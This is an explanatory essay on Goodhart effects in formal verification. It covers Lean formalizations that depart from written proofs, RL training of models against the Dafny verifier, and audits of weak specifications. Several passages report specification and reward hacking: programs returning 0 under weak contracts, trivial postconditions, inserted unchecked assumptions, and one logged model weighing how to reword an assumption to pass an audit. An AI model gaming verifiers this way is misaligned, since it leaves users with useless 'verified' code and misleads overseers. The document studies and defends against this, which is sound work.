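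A cubic polynomial shows the difference. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Suppose someone takes the roots to be −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, writes *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and argues that both factors are non-negative on this range. The factorization is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative when *x* < 1.

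The theorem is true. The double root is 1, so the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative on the stated range. When a user gave ChatGPT the wrong proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean, it found the right multiplicities and returned a correct proof instead. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

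Bastounis and colleagues describe the procedure behind this as a loop in which the AI revises its formal proof, using the written one as a guide, until Lean accepts it. No step compares the two arguments, so the loop can succeed whether the AI repairs an error or replaces a good argument with a different good one. If the written proof is wrong, an AI working for Lean's acceptance has a reason to depart from it. This departure is a Goodhart effect if people use acceptance as a proxy for the quality of the written proof, but it helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

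### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found is in an estimate about undoing a derivative. Let *F* be a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero, and let *N* be the derivative in a certain fixed direction. The estimate bounds the solution of *N*φ = *F*, written *N*⁻¹*F*, in terms of *F*. With ‖·‖ₘ for the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to order *m*, the two versions are:

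```
written paper:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean version:    ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*. The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes *F* as a sum of waves with frequencies *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies each wave by up to |*k*|ᵐ, and undoing *N* can multiply it by one further power of |*k*|. Control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* makes the waves shrink like |*k*|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so the terms of the final sum shrink like |*k*|⁻³. In two dimensions such a sum converges if its terms shrink like a power of |*k*| steeper than |*k*|⁻², so |*k*|⁻³ is enough. The Lean proof uses |*k*|⁻⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

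The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions with the same data must coincide. OpenAI needs this because C requires that no smooth solution exists, and one solution that blows up would not be enough if another could stay smooth. One step bounds the contribution of the pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius *R*. *B* measures the size of the difference between the two velocities around that ball, and *A* measures how steeply the difference varies:

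```
written paper:   (C/R) · [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean version:    C · [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms agree once the factor 1/*R* is multiplied out, but the rest differs, and *A* appears only in the Lean version. The written proof uses a known theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators and an inequality that introduces the steepness *A*. One possible reason is that a theorem must be formalized before a Lean proof can use it. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time rather than almost every time.

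When asked about each of these steps, ChatGPT pointed out the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and neither mismatch is evidence that it is. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

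That seems right, though how much it matters depends on the reader. Someone who uses only the main theorem loses nothing, but someone who borrows the first estimate for a function with only *m* + 4 well-behaved derivatives is relying on a step that Lean never checked. A prose translation of the Lean proof would still need review, because somebody would have to confirm that it matched the code.

### How hard is faithful translation?

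Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", as they summarize it informally. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if *n* exists.

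For example, the equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 has a solution for every *n*, namely *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so no smallest exception exists. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. A faithful translator would have to notice the problem and refuse.

No algorithm can always detect it. For any computer program, there is a family of polynomial equations, one for each input *n*, such that each equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on that input. The number *n* in the textbook then exists only if the program runs forever on some input. Deciding whether a program halts on a given input is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not be enough. We could use it to test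 the inputs one at a time, but if the program halted on all of them, the testing would never end. The full proof also rules out every other method, for equations with at least nine unknowns. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

The theorem applies to a translator that must answer correctly for every text in an infinite family, so it does not imply that any ordinary paper is hard to translate. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, yet Dafny can prove that most of the programs people give it do. The theorem does not cover a translator that may answer "don't know", and it might not cover one that writes the existence of *n* into the formal statement as an explicit assumption. A human reader faces the same difficulty with texts from this family. The theorem also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because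 the Lean proof reached the same conclusion by a different route.

Bastounis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the Lean versions matched the textbooks. Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books, reported that Meta counted 56 per cent of its target statements as formalized, but that he could not find one without a fatal error. His finding covers only one book, but it shows that the number of declarations Lean accepts can far exceed the number that are faithful to the source.

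### Solved problems and understanding

Once a theorem is certain, its written proof matters mainly because people learn from it. Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used Goodhart's law to argue in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that this purpose was at risk. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, so solving problems could serve as a proxy for the rest. Tao expects AI to break this link because it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure, and because companies profit from achievements they can easily advertise.

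Tao states the goal of problem-solving five times, each version fixing a flaw in the one before. "Solve as many problems as possible" allows false proofs, so he adds verification. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so he adds clear communication. The fourth version requires other mathematicians to digest and accept the result, and the fifth requires them to work it into the standard theory of the field. Lean helps with verification, but the later stages are slow and depend on people. Tao would call a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a checker has accepted it.

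Three days after the announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying. The medallists fear that a rush of AI solutions, announced without proper write-ups or credit to earlier work, will damage that process. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal Goodhart effect. Proof and understanding went together as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it, but with AI they can now solve problems without understanding them.

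Some mathematicians dispute the goal itself. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. For those who mainly want the answer, the Lean proof of C is close to what they want.

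Others accept the goal but think checked proofs serve it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. He argues that building on verified machine proofs expands what they can do. A formal proof can also be studied. Bastounis and colleagues could trace the extra derivative to the line of code that introduced it, which is hard to do with a vague written argument. But they doubt that mathematicians will read millions of lines of Lean in search of ideas.

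M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accuses the medallists of overlooking their own institutions, which rewarded the production of papers for decades before AI became good at it. If he is right, AI has intensified an existing Goodhart effect, which mathematicians can partly remedy themselves.

It is still unclear whether the Navier–Stokes proof has added to understanding. The declaration came too soon to be evidence, since nobody can digest a proof of more than a hundred pages in three days. OpenAI published a written proof and a description of the mechanism, the stretching vortex and the cancelling terms, which specialists may be able to use elsewhere. Its next large release, more than 700 papers in October, is less encouraging. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found them "atrociously written" and in some cases wrong, despite some tremendous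 ideas.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, similar to the credit traditionally given for new proofs. This would reward work that Lean doesn't do, but it would also create a new target. Tao warns that exposition can be over-optimized too, because a very polished proof may hide which steps were difficult, and so be easy to read but hard to learn from.

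## Training a model against the Dafny verifier

In the mathematical cases, it was hard to tell whether provers tended toward flawed statements or came across them by chance. Training offers better evidence because researchers can compare what a model writes before and after they reward it for passing a checker, and can repeat the run with a different reward. Several groups have done this with Dafny, the language in which a program that always returns 0 passed verification as a way to find the maximum of a list.

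### How verifier reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program adjusts it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. With *verifier reward*, the score comes from a checker such as Dafny, so nobody has to grade the attempts. A common method has the model write several programs for the same task and compares the reward *r* of each with the rest of its group:

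```
advantage of a program = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose one of eight programs earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.1. The mean is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.30, so the successful program has an advantage of 2.6 and the others −0.4. Training makes the successful kind of program more likely and the other kind less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so a program that passes because its postcondition is weak is reinforced as much as one that solves the problem.

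Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks came from an existing benchmark of programming exercises translated into Dafny, with 618 used for training and 265 for validation. Each task had an English description, a contract (preconditions and postconditions) and an empty method for the model to fill in.

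The reward was 1 if a program built, verified and passed a check for cheating, 0.1 if it built and passed the check but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The check confirmed that the contract was unchanged and looked for commands such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

Tan defines *strict success* as a program that verifies, leaves the protected parts of the task unchanged and uses no forbidden commands. The *hack rate* is the share of verified programs that are not strict successes. If 100 programs verify and 20 of them do so only because the model weakened the contract, the hack rate is 20 per cent. But a program that exploits a contract that was weak from the start still counts as a strict success, so the Goodhart effect can be large even when the hack rate is zero.

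### Rising reward and two revealing programs

| Checkpoint | Training step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| Best validation | 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Final | 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

A program earns 0.1 just for building, so these rewards can be higher than the share of programs that verified. A validation reward of 0.581 means between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs verified, depending on how many of the others built. The initial reward of 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that built without verifying.

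Tan interprets the late fall in validation reward, while training reward kept rising, as overfitting to the training tasks. Overfitting is a different problem from a Goodhart effect. Training and validation reward measure success by the same proxy, so the proxy could have been diverging from the goal even while both rewards were rising. Tan had to read the programs to find out whether this had happened.

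The training system logged the model's answers to the same five validation tasks at each checkpoint. Over the run, these answers became shorter and more alike. For a task called "Cowbell Packing", the contract required only a non-negative result, like the weak contract for the maximum of a list. The model's program returned 0, which meets the contract but does not solve the packing problem. Dafny checked the contract correctly, whereas Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used deliberately buggy checkers to study the same kind of exploitation.

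The "Farm-area" task came with a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that calculates *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 from the farm's dimensions *a* and *b*, and the contract required the result to equal that function's value. The model wrote a one-line program that called this function. Tan counts this as specification hacking because the model did not work out the formula. But the program is a failure only if the task is meant to test whether the model can do that, since a user who wanted the area would get the right number every time and might well prefer this program to one that repeated the calculation.

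The Cowbell contract permits far too many answers, while the Farm-area contract permits only one and states it. When the required calculation is a single line, a complete contract almost has to include it, just as the full postconditions for absolute value repeated the code. Removing such contracts from the training data may therefore give the model better practice but also discard some of the contracts that would be most useful to users.

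Cowbell Packing is a clearer example of a Goodhart effect than the Erdős problems, because training repeatedly reinforced whatever passed the verifier. However, the untrained model could barely write Dafny that verified, so "return 0" probably replaced failed attempts more often than it replaced real solutions. The harm is that a useless program is now formally verified.

Tan also saw the model settle into templates that built but did not verify, which earned the 0.1. Tan inspected five of the 265 tasks and calls the inspection diagnostic rather than exhaustive. Five tasks are enough to show that these things happened, but not to estimate how much of the 0.581 they account for.

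### What filtering the tasks achieved

Tan addressed the problem by removing bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the contract leaked. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It removed 71 per cent of the tasks from the source used in the first run and 42 per cent of the rest. It also removed tasks that were faithful but too easy, so these percentages are not rates of faulty contracts.

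In a new run on the filtered tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The difference between 0.097 and the first run's final 0.539 doesn't show how much reward came from hacking, because the new tasks were harder, came from more sources, and required a different answer format. These changes could lower the reward even if the model had never exploited a contract.

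The fall from 0.247 to 0.097 doesn't measure hacking either. Training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same steps, so the model was getting worse even on its training tasks. A model that built every program and verified none would score 0.1, so the model could have scored its final 0.097 without verifying any programs.

The filtered tasks probably gave the model less to learn from. If each attempt verifies with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 83 per cent when *p* is 0.2 but only 8 per cent when *p* is 0.01. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but sparser. The easy, exploitable tasks had supplied much of the variation that training depends on.

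Grading a random sample of the first run's verified programs by hand would give a better estimate of hacking in that run. Testing the first model on the filtered tasks, in its original answer format, would also help.

Tan then trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try each task up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The thesis abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7 per cent, but that is the smaller model's staged reward after one attempt. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed to attribute the improvement to the error messages. Of 90 successes in the validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt, so the model had mostly become better at first attempts.

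### When the model writes the specification

Tan's model could not change the contract it was given. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) instead gave its models a finished program and asked them to write the specification, along with any other annotations Dafny needed to prove it. Rewarding verification alone then encourages weak specifications, because the model can drop any clause that is hard to prove.

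Yan and colleagues therefore added a *subset reward* for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, and Dafny decided whether a candidate qualified by trying to prove two implications:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  new precondition
reference precondition  ⇒  (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

To pass the subset test, a new specification must cover every input that the reference specification covers, and any output it permits on those inputs must also satisfy the reference. For example, a specification for the maximum of a list that doesn't require the result to be an element of the list passes verification with a correct program, but fails the subset test against a full reference.

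All the models first learned from examples. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show what each reward added:

| Training | Specifications that verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 53.3% | 27.9% |
| Examples, then verification reward | 89.1% | 30.7% |
| Examples, then verification and subset rewards | 78.1% | 49.8% |

The verification reward raised the verified share by 36 percentage points, but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Adding the subset reward reduced the first gain but produced many more strong specifications. Models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off. This comparison is better controlled than Tan's before-and-after runs, because the models, programs and test set stayed the same while the reward changed.

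Some of the weak specifications were absurd. For a method that sets up a game board, one model wrote a specification stating that 500 is at most 5,000 and that "abc" equals "abc". Such clauses are fairly easy to filter out, but they were rare among the failures of the 3-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues examined 115 of those failures and classed 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial ones consisted only of `true`, and the fourth stated only that something equalled itself.

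The counts come from a model trained with the full Re:Form method, so they don't measure how common trivial specifications are under verification reward alone. The weak category also includes some cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons, such as a parsing error. Still, a filter for vacuous specifications alone would have missed nearly all the weak ones.

A specification that accurately describes a program may also describe its bugs. In a small demonstration, Yan and colleagues gave their model six short programs with hidden assumptions or errors. For a faulty absolute-value method, the model wrote the correct postcondition, that the result is non-negative and equals either the input or its negative. Dafny rejected the program, which usefully exposed the bug. But a model rewarded for verification would receive nothing for that specification and would be pushed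 towards a weaker one that the faulty code could satisfy.

### Testing specifications with wrong answers

The subset reward also depends on the quality of the reference. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that searches a list for a name. The reference guarantees only that if the method returns "found", the name is in the list, so a method that always returned "not found" would satisfy it. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a guarantee about the first item in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference, so it earned full credit, and covering the remaining items would not have increased its reward.

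Huang and colleagues instead test whether a specification rejects outputs that the program cannot produce. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. For the search method, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs, the Re:Form-style specification rejected five, and the SpecRL specification rejected all eight.

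The reward has four parts, each available only after the previous stage succeeds:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains readable Dafny | 0.05 |
| It compiles | 0.15 |
| It verifies | 0.30 |
| It rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

The total reward is zero if the model changes the program, adds an `assume` statement or writes a trivial condition such as `ensures true`. Without the penalty for trivial conditions, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 just for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20.

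After reinforcement learning with SpecRL, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24.3 per cent of the wrong outputs on a test set of longer programs not used in training, up from 18.2 per cent. A Re:Form-style reward gave 17.6 per cent. SpecRL also nearly doubled the share of specifications that verified, but only to 10.4 per cent, so the rejection figures must include many specifications that Dafny could not prove.

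Huang and colleagues removed each of the two main parts of the reward in turn, using a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the wrong-output tests, rejection fell from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent. Without the verification stage, it rose to 29.4 per cent, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning began. A specification can reject more wrong outputs by also rejecting right ones, and in the extreme case a postcondition of `false` rejects every output. Verification prevents this, while the wrong-output tests discourage specifications that accept everything. The researchers did not test the reward without the penalties, so how much those contribute is unknown.

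Building 58,256 tests for about 5,000 programs cost roughly $250. The tests cover only some wrong outputs, and they define correct behavior as whatever the program does. Someone still has to decide whether the program does what its users want.

### Larger models and fixed contracts

The largest recent experiment returns to Tan's arrangement, in which the contract is given. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, which could run Dafny repeatedly before settling on an answer. An audit compares the submitted contract with the original and looks for places where the model has assumed what it was supposed to prove. Its verdict overrides Dafny's:

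| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, contract unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies, but with an altered contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit depends on how much of the original contract the program satisfies. Ma and colleagues count the required proof steps before the model writes anything, so the model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. They also give postconditions the most weight. With equal weights, a program that proved only the easy steps could score about as well as one that made real progress on the postcondition.

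For the 35-billion-parameter model, the share of held-out programs that passed both Dafny and the audit rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent under a plain pass-or-fail reward in otherwise matching conditions. Audit failures fell to almost none, which suggests that removing the incentive for these forms of cheating largely stopped them.

One logged attempt shows why the audit was necessary. The model worked out that the contract was impossible to satisfy, then inserted an unchecked assumption. Dafny accepted the program, but the audit rejected it. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. This is more direct evidence of a search for loopholes than the automatic proofs of flawed Erdős statements.

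The audit checks that the model has not tampered with the contract, but not whether the contract was adequate in the first place. It would pass the Cowbell program, whose contract is intact and whose proof is genuine. The 93.5 per cent therefore measures strict success in roughly Tan's sense. The programs come from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code. Tan's filter had rejected a third of the DafnyBench tasks it was applied to for being unfaithful, leaky or too easy.

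Ma and colleagues also tried a task with a measure of success outside the contract. The model had to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and prove properties of a separate, simplified program that described the required behaviour. They graded the fix with the project's tests, which the model could not see. Before this stage of training, 76.1 per cent of attempts included a fully verified program, but only 59.6 per cent fixed the problem. At least 16.5 per cent of attempts therefore included a fully verified program without fixing the problem.

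Training raised these figures to peaks of 88.1 and 72.5 per cent, with help from a second model that specialized in writing proofs. Without that model, the verified share still rose from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent, but the share of successful repairs showed no clear trend. The project tests also contributed to the training reward, so the improvement in repairs doesn't show what the verifier reward would have achieved alone.

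## Certificates for AI-written programs

Most people who use an AI-written program had no part in training the model that wrote it. They receive a finished program, sometimes labelled "verified", and must decide how much to rely on it. Vempaty and colleagues audited thousands of accepted programs to find out how much Dafny had proved about them.

### A three-part audit

They divide verification into three properties, which they call surfaces, and check each one only on programs that passed the check before it:

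| Surface | Question | Check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptance | Does the verifier accept the program? | Run Dafny | Missing or empty postconditions |
| B: link | Does the proof concern a separately written specification? | Look for a postcondition that names a definition from the specification file | A specification that is itself weak |
| C: fidelity | Does the specification capture the requirement? | Try it on right and wrong outputs | Requirements that no test exercises |

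Surface B matters because some AI pipelines produce two files, one that defines a correct answer and one that contains the program. Even if the definition is excellent, Dafny doesn't check the program against it unless a postcondition in the program file refers to it. The check for this reference takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it is crude. It rejects a method with a complete postcondition written directly into the program, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, and accepts one whose postcondition refers to a definition consisting only of `true`.

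Vempaty and colleagues developed the check after auditing their own system before its launch. About 27 per cent of the components that Dafny had accepted had no such link, though the team cautions that confirming this estimate would require the original records.

### What Dafny proved about 1,625 programs

They then audited a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at every problem in three collections of programming exercises, of which HumanEval is the simplest.

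| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a linked postcondition | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the basic tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved that the program finishes and avoids certain run-time errors, but nothing general about whether it returns the right answer.

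The prompt largely explains this. It included a worked example from Li and colleagues, which Vempaty and colleagues reused word for word. The example has a method with no postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements, each giving the right result for a particular input. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. The prompt never asked for postconditions, and Opus 4.7 followed the example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the summary figure rather than the pipeline, because readers may take "99.1 per cent verified" to mean that the programs have been proved correct.

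They also warn that a missing link does not make a specification empty, so the 3.4 per cent of accepted programs with an unlinked postcondition may include some with good ones. The 94.7 per cent with no postcondition is stronger evidence, because such a program has no stated requirement on its result, however its author arranged the files. But that figure comes from one model following one prompt, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

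Of the 1,640 HumanEval attempts, 92.6 per cent passed the basic tests and 77.4 per cent passed a stricter set called HumanEval+. Dafny also accepted 106 programs that failed the basic tests, so its certificates were little evidence that a program worked and would have added little for a user who tested the programs.

Programs with a postcondition passed the basic tests less often than those without one (80.2% versus 94.2%). The model may have written more specifications for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing them harms code.

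The prompt explains the missing postconditions without any selection, so they are not clear evidence of a Goodhart effect. The pipeline sent rejected programs back for repair, which could favour programs with few or weak postconditions, but nobody measured whether it did. The risk would be greater if developers started to compete on acceptance rates, because leaving out postconditions is an easy way to raise those rates.

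### Linked specifications and hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues built VCG, a pipeline in which separate AI agents plan the program, write the specification, write the code and prove it correct. VCG counts a component as verified only if it passes the surface B check. For two collections of Rust problems, they configured VCG to verify every component, then ran hidden tests on the resulting code.

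| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak or mistaken specifications are an obvious explanation for the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues list several others:

- The translation from Dafny to Rust may have introduced an error.
- The pipeline may have combined correct components incorrectly.
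- The code connecting a program to its tests may have converted data wrongly.
- The tests may have contained wrong answers.
- A correct program may have run out of time or memory.

They did not sort the failures by cause, so the percentages are not rates of faulty specifications. A program can also pass every test despite a poor specification. Of the 1,545 fully verified VeriContest programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of these also had specifications that passed a comparison with the benchmark's own. The other 781 had working code but a specification that failed the comparison, which was the most common outcome. The comparison rejects any precondition stronger or weaker than the reference, so some of the 781 may have good postconditions.

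### A convolution contract that fixes only the length

Weak specifications can enter a dataset before any model tries to satisfy them. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). *Vericoding* is their name for having an AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They took the tasks from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and software documentation, often using AI models to translate between languages.

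One task comes from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. It asks for the convolution of two lists, a sum of products used in signal processing. The convolution of [1, 2] and [3, 4] is [3, 10, 8]. The Lean contract requires both lists to be non-empty and guarantees only this:

```
result.length = arr1.length + arr2.length - 1
```

A program that returns [0, 0, 0] meets the specification. The Verus version, translated from the Lean one, has the same defect. Bursuc and colleagues used an AI judge to compare translations with their sources, but this can't reveal a weakness already in the source.

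Another task, from an older benchmark, asks for a sorted list without duplicates. Its main condition applies to every number *x*:

```
x ∈ result  ↔  (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)
```

The author presumably meant that the result contains each element of the original list *l* exactly once. But if the program leaves out an element, that element's count is zero, so both sides of the condition are false and the condition holds. Any sorted selection of distinct elements therefore passes, including the empty list. A model returned the empty list with a valid proof. The fix is to require separately that the result has the same elements as *l* and that each of them appears once.

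It is debatable whether the model did anything wrong. In these experiments the models worked from the formal specification without a separate description of the task, although function names such as `convolve` hinted at its purpose. Bursuc and colleagues say of the Dafny results that models were "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak". Either way, the benchmark's success rates of 82 per cent for Dafny, 44 per cent for Verus and 27 per cent for Lean include trivial solutions.

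Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source. Roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations. The rates among all tasks may be lower, because weak specifications, like flawed Erdős statements, are probably more common among successes. They reported one Lean collection separately because its specifications were weaker. GPT-5 solved 38.0 per cent of that collection and 17.9 per cent of the other Lean tasks, though the collections may differ in other ways.

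They kept flawed tasks in the release, partly because repairing specifications is an essential part of verification work. They also argue that a task with a weak specification is still valid, only different from the one intended. This is reasonable if the benchmark measures skill at proving, but not if people read its scores as the share of useful programs that AI can deliver with a proof.

### Measuring what a specification permits

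Dafny can help test the specification as well as the program. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses it to attempt two proofs. The first is the usual proof that the program meets its specification. The second is a proof that any output that satisfies the specification equals the program's output. Suppose a method returns the larger of two numbers, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as the first. For the inputs 3 and 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also permits 4, so the second proof fails.

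Zeng and colleagues applied this test to three older Dafny collections. The pass rate was 76 per cent for Dafny-Synthesis, 61 per cent for CloverBench and 43 per cent for DafnyBench, which was not designed to have complete specifications. A pass is a proof, but a failure may only mean that Dafny could not find one.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with a tool of the same name that produces evidence for either answer. In the paper's terms, a specification is *strong* if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it permits more than one for some input. The tool first tries to prove that a specification is strong. It writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then runs Dafny to prove that the outputs are equal. Since Dafny uses only the method's contract and ignores its body, the proof can succeed only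 if the contract fixes the output.

If this fails, DafnyCert alters the original program, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them on sample inputs. If any version's output differs from the original's, that proves the specification is weak. For example, one method in the dataset calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only a non-negative result, so Dafny still accepted the method when DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the altered version returns 0. Anyone can confirm the difference by running both programs, without having to trust DafnyCert.

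The dataset contained 3,910 verified methods from VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis. DafnyCert settled 91.3 per cent of them automatically, and Silva and colleagues completed the rest, mostly with an AI agent whose certificates had to pass the same validation. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. That proportion is weak evidence about Dafny code in general, because VeriEquivBench includes many specifications that its creators knew to be incomplete.

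Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications previously labelled strong were weak. These labels recorded which step of an AI pipeline had produced each specification, so nobody had assessed the specifications themselves. Human annotators had labelled Dafny-Synthesis much more accurately, but about a tenth of the specifications they called strong were also weak.

Selection may have made the VeriEquivBench result worse through another regressional Goodhart effect. Silva and colleagues had to exclude 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, and a specification that requires little is easier to verify. The supposedly strong specifications that remained were therefore probably weaker than those excluded.

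A postcondition that requires the result to be exactly 0 is strong by this definition, whatever the task, because it allows only one output, even if that output is wrong. Zeng and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty when they asked models to write both the program and the specification for new problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, at only 2.65 per cent, and in many of these pairs the specification accurately described a simplified program that didn't do what the user wanted. Zeng and colleagues address this by translating the specification back into prose and asking the user to confirm it, though in their experiments another AI model stood in for the user.

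The definition can also count a good specification as weak because it permits several answers, as it should if a user wants the position of any 7 in a list. DafnyCert handles only deterministic methods. Both of its sources consist of short exercises, so industrial code would probably be harder.

### Trying a specification on wrong answers

The third tool, Post2Exe, compares a specification with known answers. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues built it to check the benchmark in *VeriContest* (2026), which contains 1,006 competition problems in Rust. It turns a postcondition into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and reports whether they satisfy the postcondition. The correct outputs come from a program that the competition website has accepted, and the wrong ones come from versions of that program with deliberate errors or from direct changes to its outputs. A typical problem has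 about 2,600 wrong outputs. The SpecRL training reward used the same basic idea.

In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition did not exclude other negative positions, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues fixed this by requiring each position to be −1 or non-negative. Their checks revealed 60 incomplete postconditions, even though human experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness.

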